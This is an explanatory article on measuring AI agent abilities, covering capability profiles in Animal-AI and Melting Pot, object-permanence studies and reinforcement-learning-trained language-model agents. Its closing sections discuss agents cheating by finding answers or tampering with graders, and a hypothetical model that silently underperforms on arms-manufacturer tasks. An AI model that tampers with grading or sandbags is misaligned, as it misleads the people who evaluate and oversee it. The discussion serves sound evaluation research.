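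Item response theory is useful to researchers who study language models because they have many models to compare. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* describes how Kipnis and colleagues fitted item response models to six benchmarks in 2025 and reduced the benchmarks to less than 3% of their 28,632 questions. A tester with one reinforcement learning agent has no population of agents to compare. A measurement layout can produce a profile from that agent's results alone, because it replaces the unknown difficulties with demands that the tester can measure. However, the tester has to know what makes the tasks difficult, whereas an exam analyst can estimate that a question is hard without knowing why.

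### The Animal-AI Olympics

The developers of measurement layouts first tried them on the Animal-AI Olympics, a contest for agents in a simulated 3D arena. An agent moves around, collects green and yellow rewards, and avoids red zones. Contestants saw an example arena with all the objects that could appear, but not the test tasks, many of which came from experiments on animals and young children. According to *A little less conversation, a little more action, please* (2024), the contest had 900 tasks, from ten levels of 30 tasks, each with three variants.

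The developers analysed 68 agents on 69 of the simpler tasks. Each task had four relevant features: the size of the reward, its distance, whether it was to the left or right, and whether it started behind the agent. The layout had two abilities, navigation and sight. It also included a *bias* towards one side and a noise level for failures that the demands did not explain. The navigation part was

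σ(navigation − distance × (1 + ½ × behind) + bias × side)

where "behind" is 1 for a reward directly behind the agent, 0.5 for one to the side and 0 for one in front. A reward behind the agent therefore counts as one and a half times as far away. "Side" is 1 for right, −1 for left and 0 for the centre. An agent that tends to turn right gets a bonus when the reward is on the right and a penalty when it is on the left.

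Here are four of the resulting profiles, with one standard deviation after each estimate:

| Agent | Success rate | Navigation (0 to 5.3) | Sight (0 to 1.9) | Noise (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juohmaru | 54% | 2.50 ± 1.08 | 0.92 ± 0.44 | 0.26 ± 0.17 |
| sparklemotion | 36% | 0.40 ± 0.38 | 0.59 ± 0.45 | 0.31 ± 0.13 |
| jinrohs | 57% | 2.98 ± 1.10 | 1.02 ± 0.42 | 0.25 ± 0.16 |
| Redstone Blockchain AI | 58% | 1.84 ± 0.68 | 1.55 ± 0.30 | 0.20 ± 0.15 |

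Juohmaru did worse as rewards became smaller, more distant or further behind it, so its profile describes it fairly well. Sparklemotion's failures did not vary with these demands, and the fit gave it low ability estimates and more noise. These estimates don't explain why it failed. The agent may act partly at random, or it may respond consistently to something that the layout leaves out.

Jinrohs and Redstone Blockchain AI have almost the same success rate, but their profiles suggest that Jinrohs navigates better and Redstone Blockchain AI sees better. Success rates alone can't show these differences. However, each difference is only about as large as its uncertainty, and 69 tasks are too few to be confident in either.

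To test the profiles, the developers held out a random 20% of the tasks, fitted the layout to the rest, and predicted the agent's success on each held-out task. They repeated this 15 times and compared the average Brier score with the score from always predicting the agent's overall success rate. The layout did better for agents with success rates between 20% and 70%. Better predictions are most useful for these agents, because the simple forecast is already nearly perfect for an agent that almost always succeeds.

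The formulas also underestimate very good agents. The layout's abilities can't be higher than the largest demand in the battery, so even an agent with both abilities at the maximum has a predicted chance of success of at most σ(5.3) × σ(1.9), or 87%, on the easiest possible task. Five contestants solved 99% of the tasks. For such an agent, the published formulas would give the layout a Brier score of about 0.03 at best, compared with 0.01 for the simple forecast.

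The tasks also came in groups of three variants, so a random split will usually leave a variant of each held-out task among the tasks used to fit the layout. Success on this test is therefore stronger evidence that profiles can predict results on similar tasks than that they can predict results on unfamiliar ones.

### Thirty agents with known abilities

Nobody knows the true abilities of the contest agents, so the developers also split into two teams for a blind test. Team A invented 30 agents, each defined by rules for how likely it was to pass a given kind of task, and generated the agents' results. Team B had to work out from these results what each agent was like.

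The tasks tested *object permanence*, the understanding that things continue to exist when out of sight. *Evaluating object permanence in embodied agents using the animal-AI environment* introduced the collection they came from, O-PIAAGETS. Team B's layout had seven abilities: object permanence, memory, sight, and four kinds of navigation (over flat ground, around lava, on platforms and up ramps). The demand on object permanence grew with how long the reward was hidden and how many places it could be in.

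Team B described about 75% of the agents correctly. It was good at finding a single weakness in an otherwise capable agent. For instance, one agent passed 95% of tasks without lava and 10% of tasks with it. The layout estimated the agent's ability to deal with lava at 0.08 out of 1. The layout's predictions had a Brier score of 0.07, compared with 0.25 for predictions based on the average success rate.

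The developers also measured the typical error for each ability on a scale from 0 to 1. Only 13 of the 30 agents depended solely on features that Team B had put in the layout, so they reported those separately:

| Ability | Error, all 30 agents | Error, 13 agents that fit the layout |
|---|---|---|
| Object permanence | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Flat navigation | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Sight | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Lava | 0.20 | 0.17 |
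| Platforms | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Ramps | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Memory | 0.15 | 0.16 |

If true abilities were spread evenly from 0 to 1, always guessing 0.5 would give an error of 0.29. The error of 0.28 for object permanence, the ability the battery is meant to measure, is therefore poor. The error of 0.13 for agents that fit the layout is much better. However, estimates of sight and memory did not improve for these agents, so having the right features did not make every ability easy to measure.

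A layout that lacks an important feature can lead to wrong conclusions, as happened with Agent 23. The agent could find hidden rewards in tasks where the reward drops behind one of three barriers, but not in other types of task. Team B had not included task type as a feature. The three-barrier tasks happened to be the only tests of object permanence without platforms, and Team B concluded that the agent had trouble with platforms and with object permanence in general.

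This wrong description predicted the agent's results very well, with a Brier score of 0.012 compared with 0.250 for the average. Platforms were correlated with task type in the held-out tasks just as in the others, so getting the cause wrong didn't make the predictions wrong. Hiding a reward behind one of three barriers on a platform would have distinguished the two explanations, just as moving the pill showed that an agent was following the floor. A tester who relies on predictive accuracy to check a profile won't notice the problem until someone builds a task like that.

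Another agent nearly always failed when a very green object hid the reward. The layout had no feature for colour, and Team B recorded a slight weakness with lava. This time the layout predicted slightly worse than the average did (0.109 compared with 0.103), which was a warning sign.

Two of the invented agents were "fraudsters", which had no object permanence and went to where they had last seen the reward. Team B concluded that both had object permanence. The fraudsters' strategy works in most tasks because the reward usually disappears at its hiding place. It fails only in some of the tasks modelled on an experiment with newly hatched chicks, where the lights go out while the reward is still moving. Only 36 of the 2,188 tasks tested object permanence in this way, so one fraudster passed 99% of all tasks and the other 94%.

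The developers suggest giving such tasks more weight, but the results already contained strong evidence of fraud. On tasks where the trick fails, one fraudster passed 25% of the time. If an agent with real object permanence passes 95%, each failure there multiplies the odds of fraud by 0.75/0.05 = 15, and two failures multiply them by 225. But the layout had no term for "goes to where it last saw the reward", so a handful of odd failures could only count as a little noise or some other small weakness.

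This test was favourable in one respect, because the developers wrote all 30 agents themselves as lists of probabilities. Trained agents can fail in ways that nobody anticipated.

### Hidden rewards, children and trained agents

In *Investigating Object Permanence in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Voudouris, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave tasks from the same collection to real agents and to 30 children aged four to seven. They used control tasks instead of a measurement layout, pairing each test of object permanence with tasks that were arranged similarly but left the reward visible.

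The tasks came in three pairs. In the *cup* tasks, a reward falls into one of three compartments, and the player has to choose a ramp and cannot go back. In the *grid* tasks, the reward falls into one of 4, 8 or 12 holes. In the *chick* tasks, it rolls to one side, sometimes during a blackout, and ends up behind a wall. Going to where the reward was last visible can work in the cup and grid tasks, but not in chick tasks with a blackout. Going behind the largest wall can work only in the chick tasks, though in many of them. An agent that relied on either strategy would therefore do badly on some of the tasks.

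Voudouris and colleagues trained five agents with PPO and five with Dreamer-v3, an algorithm that learns to predict how its environment will change. Agent 1 of each kind practised only basic tasks, such as going around a wall. Agent 3 also practised all the control tasks. Agent 4 practised the basic tasks, 300 control tasks and 300 of the object permanence tests. The researchers compared them with agents that moved at random and with a "heuristic" agent, which follows fixed rules: approach any visible reward, avoid red zones and go around walls. The heuristic agent has no memory. These are the percentages of tasks that some of them passed:

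| Player | Basic | Cup, visible | Cup, hidden | Grid, visible | Grid, hidden | Chick, visible | Chick, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 34.4 | 12.5 | 6.7 | 8.7 | 3.3 | 7.2 | 3.1 |
| PPO 1 | 75.2 | 5.4 | 0.0 | 28.3 | 0.0 | 11.6 | 0.0 |
| PPO 3 | 37.4 | 6.5 | 0.3 | 36.7 | 0.0 | 12.5 | 1.6 |
| Dreamer 1 | 80.5 | 4.2 | 2.1 | 44.2 | 3.7 | 12.9 | 6.7 |
| Dreamer 3 | 18.3 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 70.4 | 5.7 | 40.6 | 21.4 |
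| Dreamer 4 | 11.0 | 6.5 | 7.0 | 20.8 | 5.7 | 26.6 | 25.4 |
| Heuristic | 98.5 | 41.8 | 11.5 | 58.0 | 3.9 | 68.4 | 48.6 |
| Children | 98.6 | 47.2 | 60.8 | 70.8 | 69.2 | 70.8 | 68.2 |

The trained agents' scores on hidden cup tasks are very weak evidence that they lack object permanence, because these agents also failed nearly all the cup tasks in which they could see the reward. A player who could reach the compartments but chose one at random would get about a third of the tasks right, so scores close to zero suggest that something went wrong before memory mattered.

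The grid tasks are more informative. Dreamer 3 passed 70.4% of those with a visible reward and 5.7% of those with a hidden one. But it had practised only the visible kind, so some of that drop may be due to unfamiliarity. Dreamer 1 had practised neither kind, so a difference in practice can't explain its drop from 44.2% to 3.7%. If abilities multiply, as in the layouts, hiding the reward cut Dreamer 1's success to about 8% of what its other abilities allowed. The same figure is 7% for the heuristic agent, which certainly has no memory, and 98% for the children.

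Dreamer 4 passed 25.4% of the hidden chick tasks, which is weak evidence of memory because the heuristic agent passed 48.6% of them without remembering anything. Dreamer 4 had also practised some of these tests. Its similar score on the visible tasks (26.6%) is therefore only weak evidence of object permanence.

Voudouris and colleagues conclude that only the children showed robust object permanence, but they limit this conclusion to the training they used. The results on the basic tasks justify that limit. Agents trained on more kinds of task mostly did worse on the basic ones. Dreamer 3 passed 18.3% of them, compared with 80.5% for Dreamer 1, although both had practised them. Later practice may have overwritten what the agents had learned earlier. The study also had only one agent for each combination of algorithm and training set, so the differences between training sets could partly be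 due to chance.

The children's figures are not strictly comparable either, because each child played at most 51 tasks, while each agent played 4,202. Only one of the children's tasks was a cup task with a visible reward, which may explain why they appear to do worse on the visible version, though the difference was not statistically significant.

### Profiles of cooperation

In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) applied measurement layouts to cooperation. They used results from a contest based on Melting Pot, a collection of simulated worlds in which agents share space and resources with others they have not met. The contest tested 26 entries on 51 new scenarios.

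The contest's organisers had labelled each scenario for the presence or absence of 16 demands, such as following a convention, returning favours or dealing with time pressure. Tešić and colleagues reduced these to seven. They dropped demands whose presence did not go with lower scores, since a demand is supposed to make a task harder, and merged those that always occurred together. Teaching, for instance, was present in exactly the same scenarios as sanctioning. The ability labelled "teaching" in the profile could therefore just as well be an ability to punish others, and more data from these scenarios could not separate the two.

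For each entry, the layout estimates a probability θ of coping with each of the seven demands and a single "base chance" ρ, which replaces θ when a task lacks that demand. The expected score on a task is the product of the seven resulting numbers. If a task has only one demand, an entry with a θ of 0.6 for that demand and a ρ of 0.95 would have an expected score of 0.6 × 0.95⁶, or about 0.44.

High-scoring entries in the contest tended to have a higher base chance, while some lower-scoring entries were better at following conventions and returning favours. The winning entry used rules its designers had written by hand for particular worlds. Tešić and colleagues suggest that several leading teams may have gained their advantage in scenarios where cooperation didn't matter, which would be a serious flaw in a contest meant to measure cooperation.

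The formula makes the base chance, ρ, hard to interpret. Tešić and colleagues describe it as the chance of success when no demand is present, but in that case the layout raises ρ to the seventh power. A base chance of 0.95 then gives an expected score of 0.70, and 0.90 gives 0.48, so small differences in ρ correspond to large differences in performance.

For most entries, the layouts predicted scores better than always guessing the entry's average, but not for two of the low-scoring entries. The seven demands had little predictive power for several others, and Tešić and colleagues interpreted only profiles that explained more than a quarter of the variation in scores. Three ordinary prediction methods, which produce no profile, had similar trouble with the same kinds of entry. The layouts were competitive with these methods, so the main reason to use a layout here is that it offers an explanation.

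They fitted the layouts to blocks of five episodes, with 16 blocks per scenario for most entries, and held out a fifth of the blocks for testing. Blocks from the same scenario could fall on both sides of the split, so most test blocks probably came from scenarios also in the training data. The test therefore measures how well the profile predicts more episodes of familiar scenarios, and gives little evidence about how well it predicts new scenarios.

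### When easier tasks are harder

Layouts assume that an agent succeeds less often as demands increase. Tešić and colleagues consider it unrealistic to model an agent as passing easy and hard tasks but failing those in between, yet a narrowly trained agent can easily behave this way. An agent that has always trained with rewards ten metres away may walk past one at three metres, and many of the Atari agents described earlier did worse when a game became easier. A logistic function that falls with difficulty can't also rise with it, so the tester would infer a mediocre navigation ability and a lot of noise when the agent has a very specific skill.

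Multiplying abilities also assumes that strength in one can't make up for weakness in another. An agent with poor sight might violate this assumption by searching the whole arena until it bumps into the reward. If its sight alone would find the reward 30% of the time and its navigation works 90% of the time, the product is 27%, but with a thorough search the agent might succeed 90% of the time. Someone who fitted the product formula to those results would conclude that the agent sees well, and would overestimate its success in an arena too large to search.

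Both problems are easier to detect if the battery varies each demand separately and over a wide range. *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (2026) takes a similar approach, using 150 task generators to test whether AI systems that generate video keep track of hidden objects. Each generator systematically varies features such as the number of objects, their paths and how long they stay hidden. A tester can then plot success against one demand at a time and check whether the decline has the shape the formula assumes.

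This is harder to achieve with existing tasks. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) combines existing benchmarks into a battery of 19,535 items with eight kinds of demand. No item reaches level 5 on any demand, and few reach level 4. Every item requires some language ability, but 97% require it only at level 1 or 2. The study raises the question of whether a model can estimate an ability correctly from demands that are so common and so low.

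Under the logistic formula, an agent with a language ability of 6 would pass 98.2% of items at level 2 on language alone, and one with an ability of 8 would pass 99.8%. A few mislabelled items could easily hide a difference that small. At level 5, the agents would pass 73% and 95%, and a few dozen items would be enough to tell them apart.

Studies can also disagree about what a system can do because their batteries cover different levels of demand. *ADELE technical blog* describes ADeLe, a method that uses written scales to rate how much of each of 18 capabilities a task requires of a language model. A study in *Nature* used ability profiles to predict how AI models would do on unfamiliar tasks. *New study’s model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026), Cambridge Judge Business School's summary of that study, reports that contradictory claims about whether AI can reason came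 from tests that demanded very different levels of the same abilities. A model with a reasoning level of 3 would look capable on a test at level 1 and incapable on a test at level 5, and neither test alone would show its limit.

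## Language-model agents trained by reinforcement learning

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. Developers first train it on an enormous and varied collection of writing, a stage called *pretraining*, and then usually on examples of good answers. Many now add reinforcement learning as a last stage, in which the model attempts tasks and a program rewards the attempts that succeed. A *language-model agent* is a language model that acts over many steps, for instance by searching the web, running code or playing a game.

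The maze agent knew nothing before training, so its ability to reach the exit in the grey maze must have come from training. If a language-model agent trains by reinforcement learning on 30 tasks and then succeeds on a 31st, it may have learned something general from the 30, or it may have been able to do the 31st all along. Its score after training fits both explanations, so a tester also has to run the model from before reinforcement learning on the same tasks and compare the scores.

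### The score before training

Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout-Time Intervention*, made this comparison with Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small open model. They used Claw-Eval, a collection of tasks in which an agent has to use several tools, recover from failures or combine information from different sources. They picked 20 tasks that the model rarely solved and generated eight variants of each, with the same tools, structure and grading but different names, dates, numbers and documents. The model trained on these 160 variants. The researchers then tested it on the 20 originals and on 179 tasks from families that had contributed nothing to training, with four attempts at each task:

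| Model | Success, 20 tasks from trained families | Success, 179 tasks from other families |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 26.3% | 54.3% |
| After ordinary reinforcement learning | 52.5% | 56.6% |
| After rollout-time intervention | 85.0% | 62.9% |

Most of the 62.9% success rate was present before training on the 20 kinds of task, so that score alone is not evidence that training produced a broadly capable agent. Ordinary reinforcement learning added 2.2 points, which could easily be chance, because with 716 independent attempts per model the standard error of the difference between two such scores is about 2.6 points. The 8.6 points from rollout-time intervention are harder to attribute to chance in the test, although another training run might give a different gain.

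The ordinary method in the table, GRPO, has the model attempt the same task several times and compares the results. It strengthens or weakens the behaviour in each attempt according to the attempt's *advantage*:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two of eight attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that task. GRPO therefore mostly reinforces what a model already does sometimes. This is a problem for tasks like the 20 hard ones, because the model failed all three screening attempts on 17 of them.

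Rollout-time intervention deals with groups in which every attempt fails. A copy of the model with access to the grading criteria looks for steps that would ruin the attempt and rewrites them. Another copy rejects any rewrite that reveals hidden information. In one example, a telephone support agent tries to run a check that only the customer can run, and the rewrite has the agent ask the customer to do it. The model then trains on the corrected attempts and is tested without corrections.

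Corrections from a much larger model worked less well than the model's own. This suggests that the model already had many of the skills the hard tasks required. Chen, Ding and colleagues reached a similar view after reading failed attempts, in which the agent often had the knowledge and tools it needed but made a small mistake early on. The original 26% may therefore reflect a few bad habits more than missing abilities, though the copy that made the corrections had the advantage of seeing the grading criteria.

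Outside the trained families, training seems mainly to have made the model more reliable at tasks it could already solve some of the time. The share of tasks that the model solved at least once rose from 32% to 94% in the trained families (averaged over one to four attempts), but only from 65% to 71% in the other families. The share of tasks in the other families that it solved on every attempt rose more, from 44% to 54%.

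Some of the remaining failures happen because the task depends on outdated or inaccessible information, or because the grader rejects a correct answer. The figures from Chen, Ding and colleagues show that the model also failed some attempts at solvable tasks, which counts against their suggestion that it has essentially reached the best possible performance on those tasks.

### Household tasks, robots and Minecraft

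*Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies a stage of training that can come before reinforcement learning and uses no rewards. Training starts from an expert's demonstrations, and at each step the model also tries its own actions and sees the results. In one version, it learns to predict these results. In another, it writes explanations of why the expert's action was better and learns from those. The paper compares these models with one that only imitated the expert.

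In ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, a model with 8 billion parameters had these success rates:

| Training | Inside the training domain | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the general-purpose model | 25.0% | 18.8% |
| Imitation only | 80.5% | 63.3% |
| Imitation and predicting results | 85.9% | 78.1% |

Learning to predict results added 5.4 points inside the training domain and 14.8 outside it. Part of this difference is because there was more room for improvement outside. The extra training removed 28% of the imitation model's failures inside the domain and 40% outside. Across three environments, three models and both versions of the method, performance outside the domain improved in all 18 comparisons, and in 11 of them it improved more than performance inside.

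Comparing raw scores inside and outside the training domain would have been misleading. On a set of search questions, every trained model scored higher outside its training domain than inside it. The untrained 8-billion-parameter model did too, scoring 37.0 outside and 21.0 inside, so the outside questions were probably easier.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues later added reinforcement learning, after which models with early experience performed better than those that had previously only imitated. But they used the models from before reinforcement learning for their tests outside the training domain. The large gains in those tests are therefore evidence for learning from the results of one's own actions, and only indirect evidence for reinforcement learning.

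In *π_RL*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied reinforcement learning to robot-control models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The models had already been pretrained and then trained on demonstrations. In one simulator, an arm had to put one of 16 kinds of object on one of 17 kinds of receptacle in one of 16 scenes. Reinforcement learning raised the success rate of a model called π0.5 on this task from 40.1% to 90.9%. In tests with new textures, unfamiliar objects or different positions, it raised the average success rate from 26.4% to 49.3%. In another simulator, the model trained in three scenes and had to complete five tasks in a row in a fourth. Reinforcement learning raised its success rate in the fourth scene from 61.3% to 79.1%.

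The model did not improve steadily on new objectives, however. After training on 45 manipulation tasks, its success on five others went up and down. Chen, Liu and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning improves performance on similar tasks but does not generalise well to new objectives.

The paper also describes the relative gains in the first simulator as comparable, at 127% on familiar combinations and 102% on unfamiliar ones, but these figures come from different versions of the method. For the version described above, the gains are 127% and 87%.

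In *Training One Model to Master Cross-Level Agentic Actions via Reinforcement Learning*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained several agents by reinforcement learning on 30 tasks in Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials, craft items and fight. They then tested the agents on more than 800 tasks. One agent used only raw mouse and keyboard commands. Another, CrossHA, could choose at every step between raw commands and more abstract ones, such as pointing at an object.

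| Tasks | Raw commands, trained | Raw commands, untrained | CrossHA, trained | CrossHA, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crafting | 96.2% | 69.8% | 83.7% | 78.8% |
| Mining | 65.2% | 28.9% | 70.7% | 40.0% |
| Fighting | 41.6% | 28.4% | 52.1% | 28.4% |

The agent with raw commands was the best at crafting tasks it had practised but scored 26 points lower on other crafting tasks, while CrossHA scored only 5 points lower. CrossHA's average success rate of 78.8% should be treated with some caution, because the paper also reports that this agent completed only 72.7% of crafting tasks at least once. If both figures cover the same tasks, the average can't be higher than 72.7%.

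The drop from 96% on trained tasks to 70% on untrained ones doesn't show how well training transferred, because that depends on how the agent scored on the untrained tasks beforehand. If it had scored 30%, training on ten crafting tasks would have raised its score by 40 percentage points. The paper reports a similar comparison for a different agent, whose commands describe short movements. With supervised training alone, that agent averaged 10.6% over the whole collection, and after reinforcement learning it averaged 39.1% on untrained tasks. The two versions may differ in other ways, but training can produce large gains on both trained and untrained tasks and still leave a gap between them.

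### When gains carry over

In the robot experiments, the gains carried over when the surroundings changed but the objective stayed the same. The ALFWorld results fit this pattern, since the test in unfamiliar rooms uses the same kinds of household task. The Claw-Eval results fit it too, since gains were small on the other task families, which have different objectives.

Crafting in Minecraft is a partial exception, because CrossHA did nearly as well when it had to make a different item, which is a new objective. But the agent uses much the same menus whatever it is making. Finding an unfamiliar block may require a different search in a different place, and CrossHA lost 31 points on untrained mining tasks. Whether the agent can reach an objective with a procedure it has practised may therefore matter more than whether the objective is new. This is a guess, since the untrained mining tasks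 may just have been harder.

Results also depend on which part of the model is trained. Chen, Liu and colleagues used reinforcement learning only on the part that generates movements, about 300 million of the model's 3.3 billion parameters. They froze the part that interprets images and instructions, so training couldn't improve the model's understanding of a new instruction. Their result on new objectives may partly reflect this choice rather than a general limit of reinforcement learning, and it comes from only five held-out tasks.

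The two Minecraft agents trained on the same 30 tasks, so their different losses on crafting can't be due to the choice of training tasks. The form of the commands is a likely cause. Similarly, changing the coordinates that an Atari agent received reduced its losses on altered games. CrossHA also had an extra training stage to learn which kind of command to use. Without that stage, it scored only 58.0% on crafting tasks it hadn't trained on, so having several kinds of command was not enough by itself.

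None of these studies varied the surroundings, the procedure and the trained part of the model separately. They also measured gains from different starting points, some from a general-purpose model and others from one already trained on demonstrations. A cleaner experiment would take a single model and test it, both before and after training, on one set of tasks with changed surroundings and another with a changed procedure.

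### Predicting how a run will end

Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026), in *Divergent Paths*, built a predictor called Precog-RM that estimates whether a particular run will succeed. It turns each action, and each response from the environment, into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A small neural network then condenses the run into a single point. For a new task, the tester supplies a few runs with known outcomes, usually four successes and four failures, and the predictor averages the points in each group. If a new run lies at distance d₁ from the average success and d₀ from the average failure, its predicted probability of success is

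e^(−d₁) / (e^(−d₁) + e^(−d₀))

With distances of 1 and 3, for example, the probability is 88%.

The researchers measured how often the predictor ranked a random successful run above a random failed run of the same task, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They used runs by three language models on three benchmarks, which covered customer service, calling software functions and diagnosing simulated patients. All the test tasks were new to the predictor. When trained on one model's runs and tested on another's, it scored 0.80 on average. Training on two other models' runs raised this to 0.84, close to the score of about 0.86 for models whose runs were included in training.

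What the predictor learned did not carry over to new benchmarks. A predictor trained on function calls scored 0.76 on customer service, while the same network with random, untrained weights scored 0.83. Different models probably fail at a task in similar ways and hit the same error messages, but the signs of trouble in a customer conversation differ from those in a medical interview.

Those tests used complete runs. Gill and colleagues tested predictions from partial runs only within each benchmark, where the predictor stopped a run once it gave an outcome a probability of at least 90%. It stopped 45% of customer-service runs early, and 84% of those predictions were correct. For function calls, it stopped 37% of runs early, and 90% of the predictions were correct. If the probabilities were accurate, at least 90% of the predictions should have been correct in both cases, so they were somewhat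 too high for customer service.

On the medical cases, its early predictions were close to chance, partly because the outcome is often open until the final diagnosis. The researchers had the same model produce that diagnosis ten times from each completed interview. In 17% to 34% of interviews, depending on the model, more than 20% but less than 80% of the diagnoses were correct.

Indirect evidence suggests that predictions from partial runs can also carry over to a new model. The researchers used the predictor to cut runs short while training Qwen3-8B on customer service tasks. The predictor had not learned from this model. In one configuration, this saved 47% of the computation, and the trained model solved 31.9% of test tasks, compared with 35.0% after training on complete runs and 20.8% before training.

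The predictor needs labelled runs of each task, and the researchers left out tasks that a model always passed or always failed. It can therefore estimate which of an agent's runs will succeed, but not whether the agent could do a task that nobody has tried, which a capability profile is meant to predict.

### Scores under different test setups

A language model needs software around it to act as an agent. This software determines what input the model receives, which tools it can use and how long it can run. The same model can get very different scores with different software.

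Suppose one model solves 60% of a set of puzzles with standard software and 90% with software its developer adapted for it, while a second model solves 75% with the standard software. The second model ranks higher when both use the standard software, but the first ranks higher when each model's best score counts.

The standard software may have held the first model back, as the six-move cap did with the maze agent. If so, 90% is the better estimate of what the model can do. But an adapted setup can also handle part of the task for the model. If it kept a list of the ideas the model had already tried, for instance, the success would depend partly on the list. A tester could check this by removing the adaptations one at a time and giving the same help to other models. Either way, someone who plans to use the model with the standard software should expect a result closer to 60%.

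An agent's result also depends on the scoring rule. In Claw-Eval, the grader multiplies the score for an agent's work by a safety factor, and the agent passes only if the result is above 0.75. An agent that earns 0.9 for its work but has a safety factor of 0.5 would score 0.45 and fail, although it would have passed on its work alone.

Randomness in an agent's actions can matter as much. π0, an earlier version of the robot-control model described above, completed 65.2% of one set of simulated tasks before reinforcement learning. When Chen, Liu and colleagues added noise to its movements, as they did during training to make it explore, its success rate fell to as low as 46.6%, depending on the amount of noise.

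Even the instructions for how to reason can determine whether an agent succeeds. Zhang, Chen and colleagues took a model that had learned to shop online by imitation and made it reason at length before acting, which it had not done in training. Its success rate fell from 47.3% to zero, so a test that used only the longer reasoning would have shown no ability to shop. On the household tasks, the same change cut the success rate from 80.5% to 25.8%.

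### Passing without the ability being tested

In the medical benchmark, the agent interviews a simulated patient and can order tests before giving a diagnosis. Gill and colleagues reran the cases without letting the agent order any tests. For between 62% and 83% of cases, depending on the model, they could not confirm that the success rate had dropped by more than 10 percentage points. In many of these cases the model could probably reach the diagnosis from the patient's answers and medical knowledge from pretraining, so a correct diagnosis is weak evidence that the agent knows which tests to order. The tests may still have helped in some of these cases, because a moderate effect is easy to miss in a few dozen runs.

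Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026), in *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, propose making changes like this a routine part of testing. A tester would remove a tool, add a fact that contradicts an earlier one or make a tool return an error, and then check how the agent's behaviour changes. They expect agents with equal success rates to respond differently to these changes and to fail in different ways once in use, but they have not yet run the experiments.

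An agent can also pass a task by cheating, for example by finding the answers or tampering with the program that grades it. The more often it cheats, the more its score overstates its ability.

Suppose two agents each pass 90% of their test runs, but one cheats in 1% of runs and the other in 60%. If the tester could prevent cheating without changing anything else, the first agent's success rate would be between 89% and 91%. The second agent's could be anywhere from 30% to 100%, because nobody knows how it would have done in the runs where it cheated. Counting only the runs without cheating doesn't solve this, since the agent may cheat mainly on the tasks it finds hardest. Cheating also doesn't show that an agent lacks the ability, because it may cheat on a task it could have done properly.

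An agent may cheat much more or less in other tests than in Gray Swan's scenarios. Still, these rates show that a tester can't treat cheating as a small error that is about the same for every model.

### Failing despite the ability

A model may also perform below its ability without saying so. Suppose a tester gives a model matched coding tasks, presented as work for either a hospital or an arms manufacturer. The model completes 30% of the hospital versions and 20% of the arms manufacturer versions, and never mentions an objection.

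The arms versions may be harder despite the matching. The tester could check this by giving both versions to other models. If those models do equally well on both, a difference in difficulty becomes a less likely explanation.

A tester who had only the arms versions would underestimate the model by at least a third and might attribute the failures to a lack of skill. Watching the runs might not correct this mistake, because a deliberate error can look the same as an unintentional one.

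A tester can ask a language model, but not the maze agent, to do a task. However, the request doesn't guarantee that the model "tries" to do it in Harding and Sharadin's sense. Game agents that pursue the wrong goal raise the same problem, but it is easier to notice because the tester can usually see them go somewhere else.

Describing the same task in several ways helps, because a model that does clearly better under one description can do at least that well. The 30% in this example is therefore a minimum, not necessarily the model's limit. If a model held back equally under every description, its scores would match and the comparison would not show that it was holding back.
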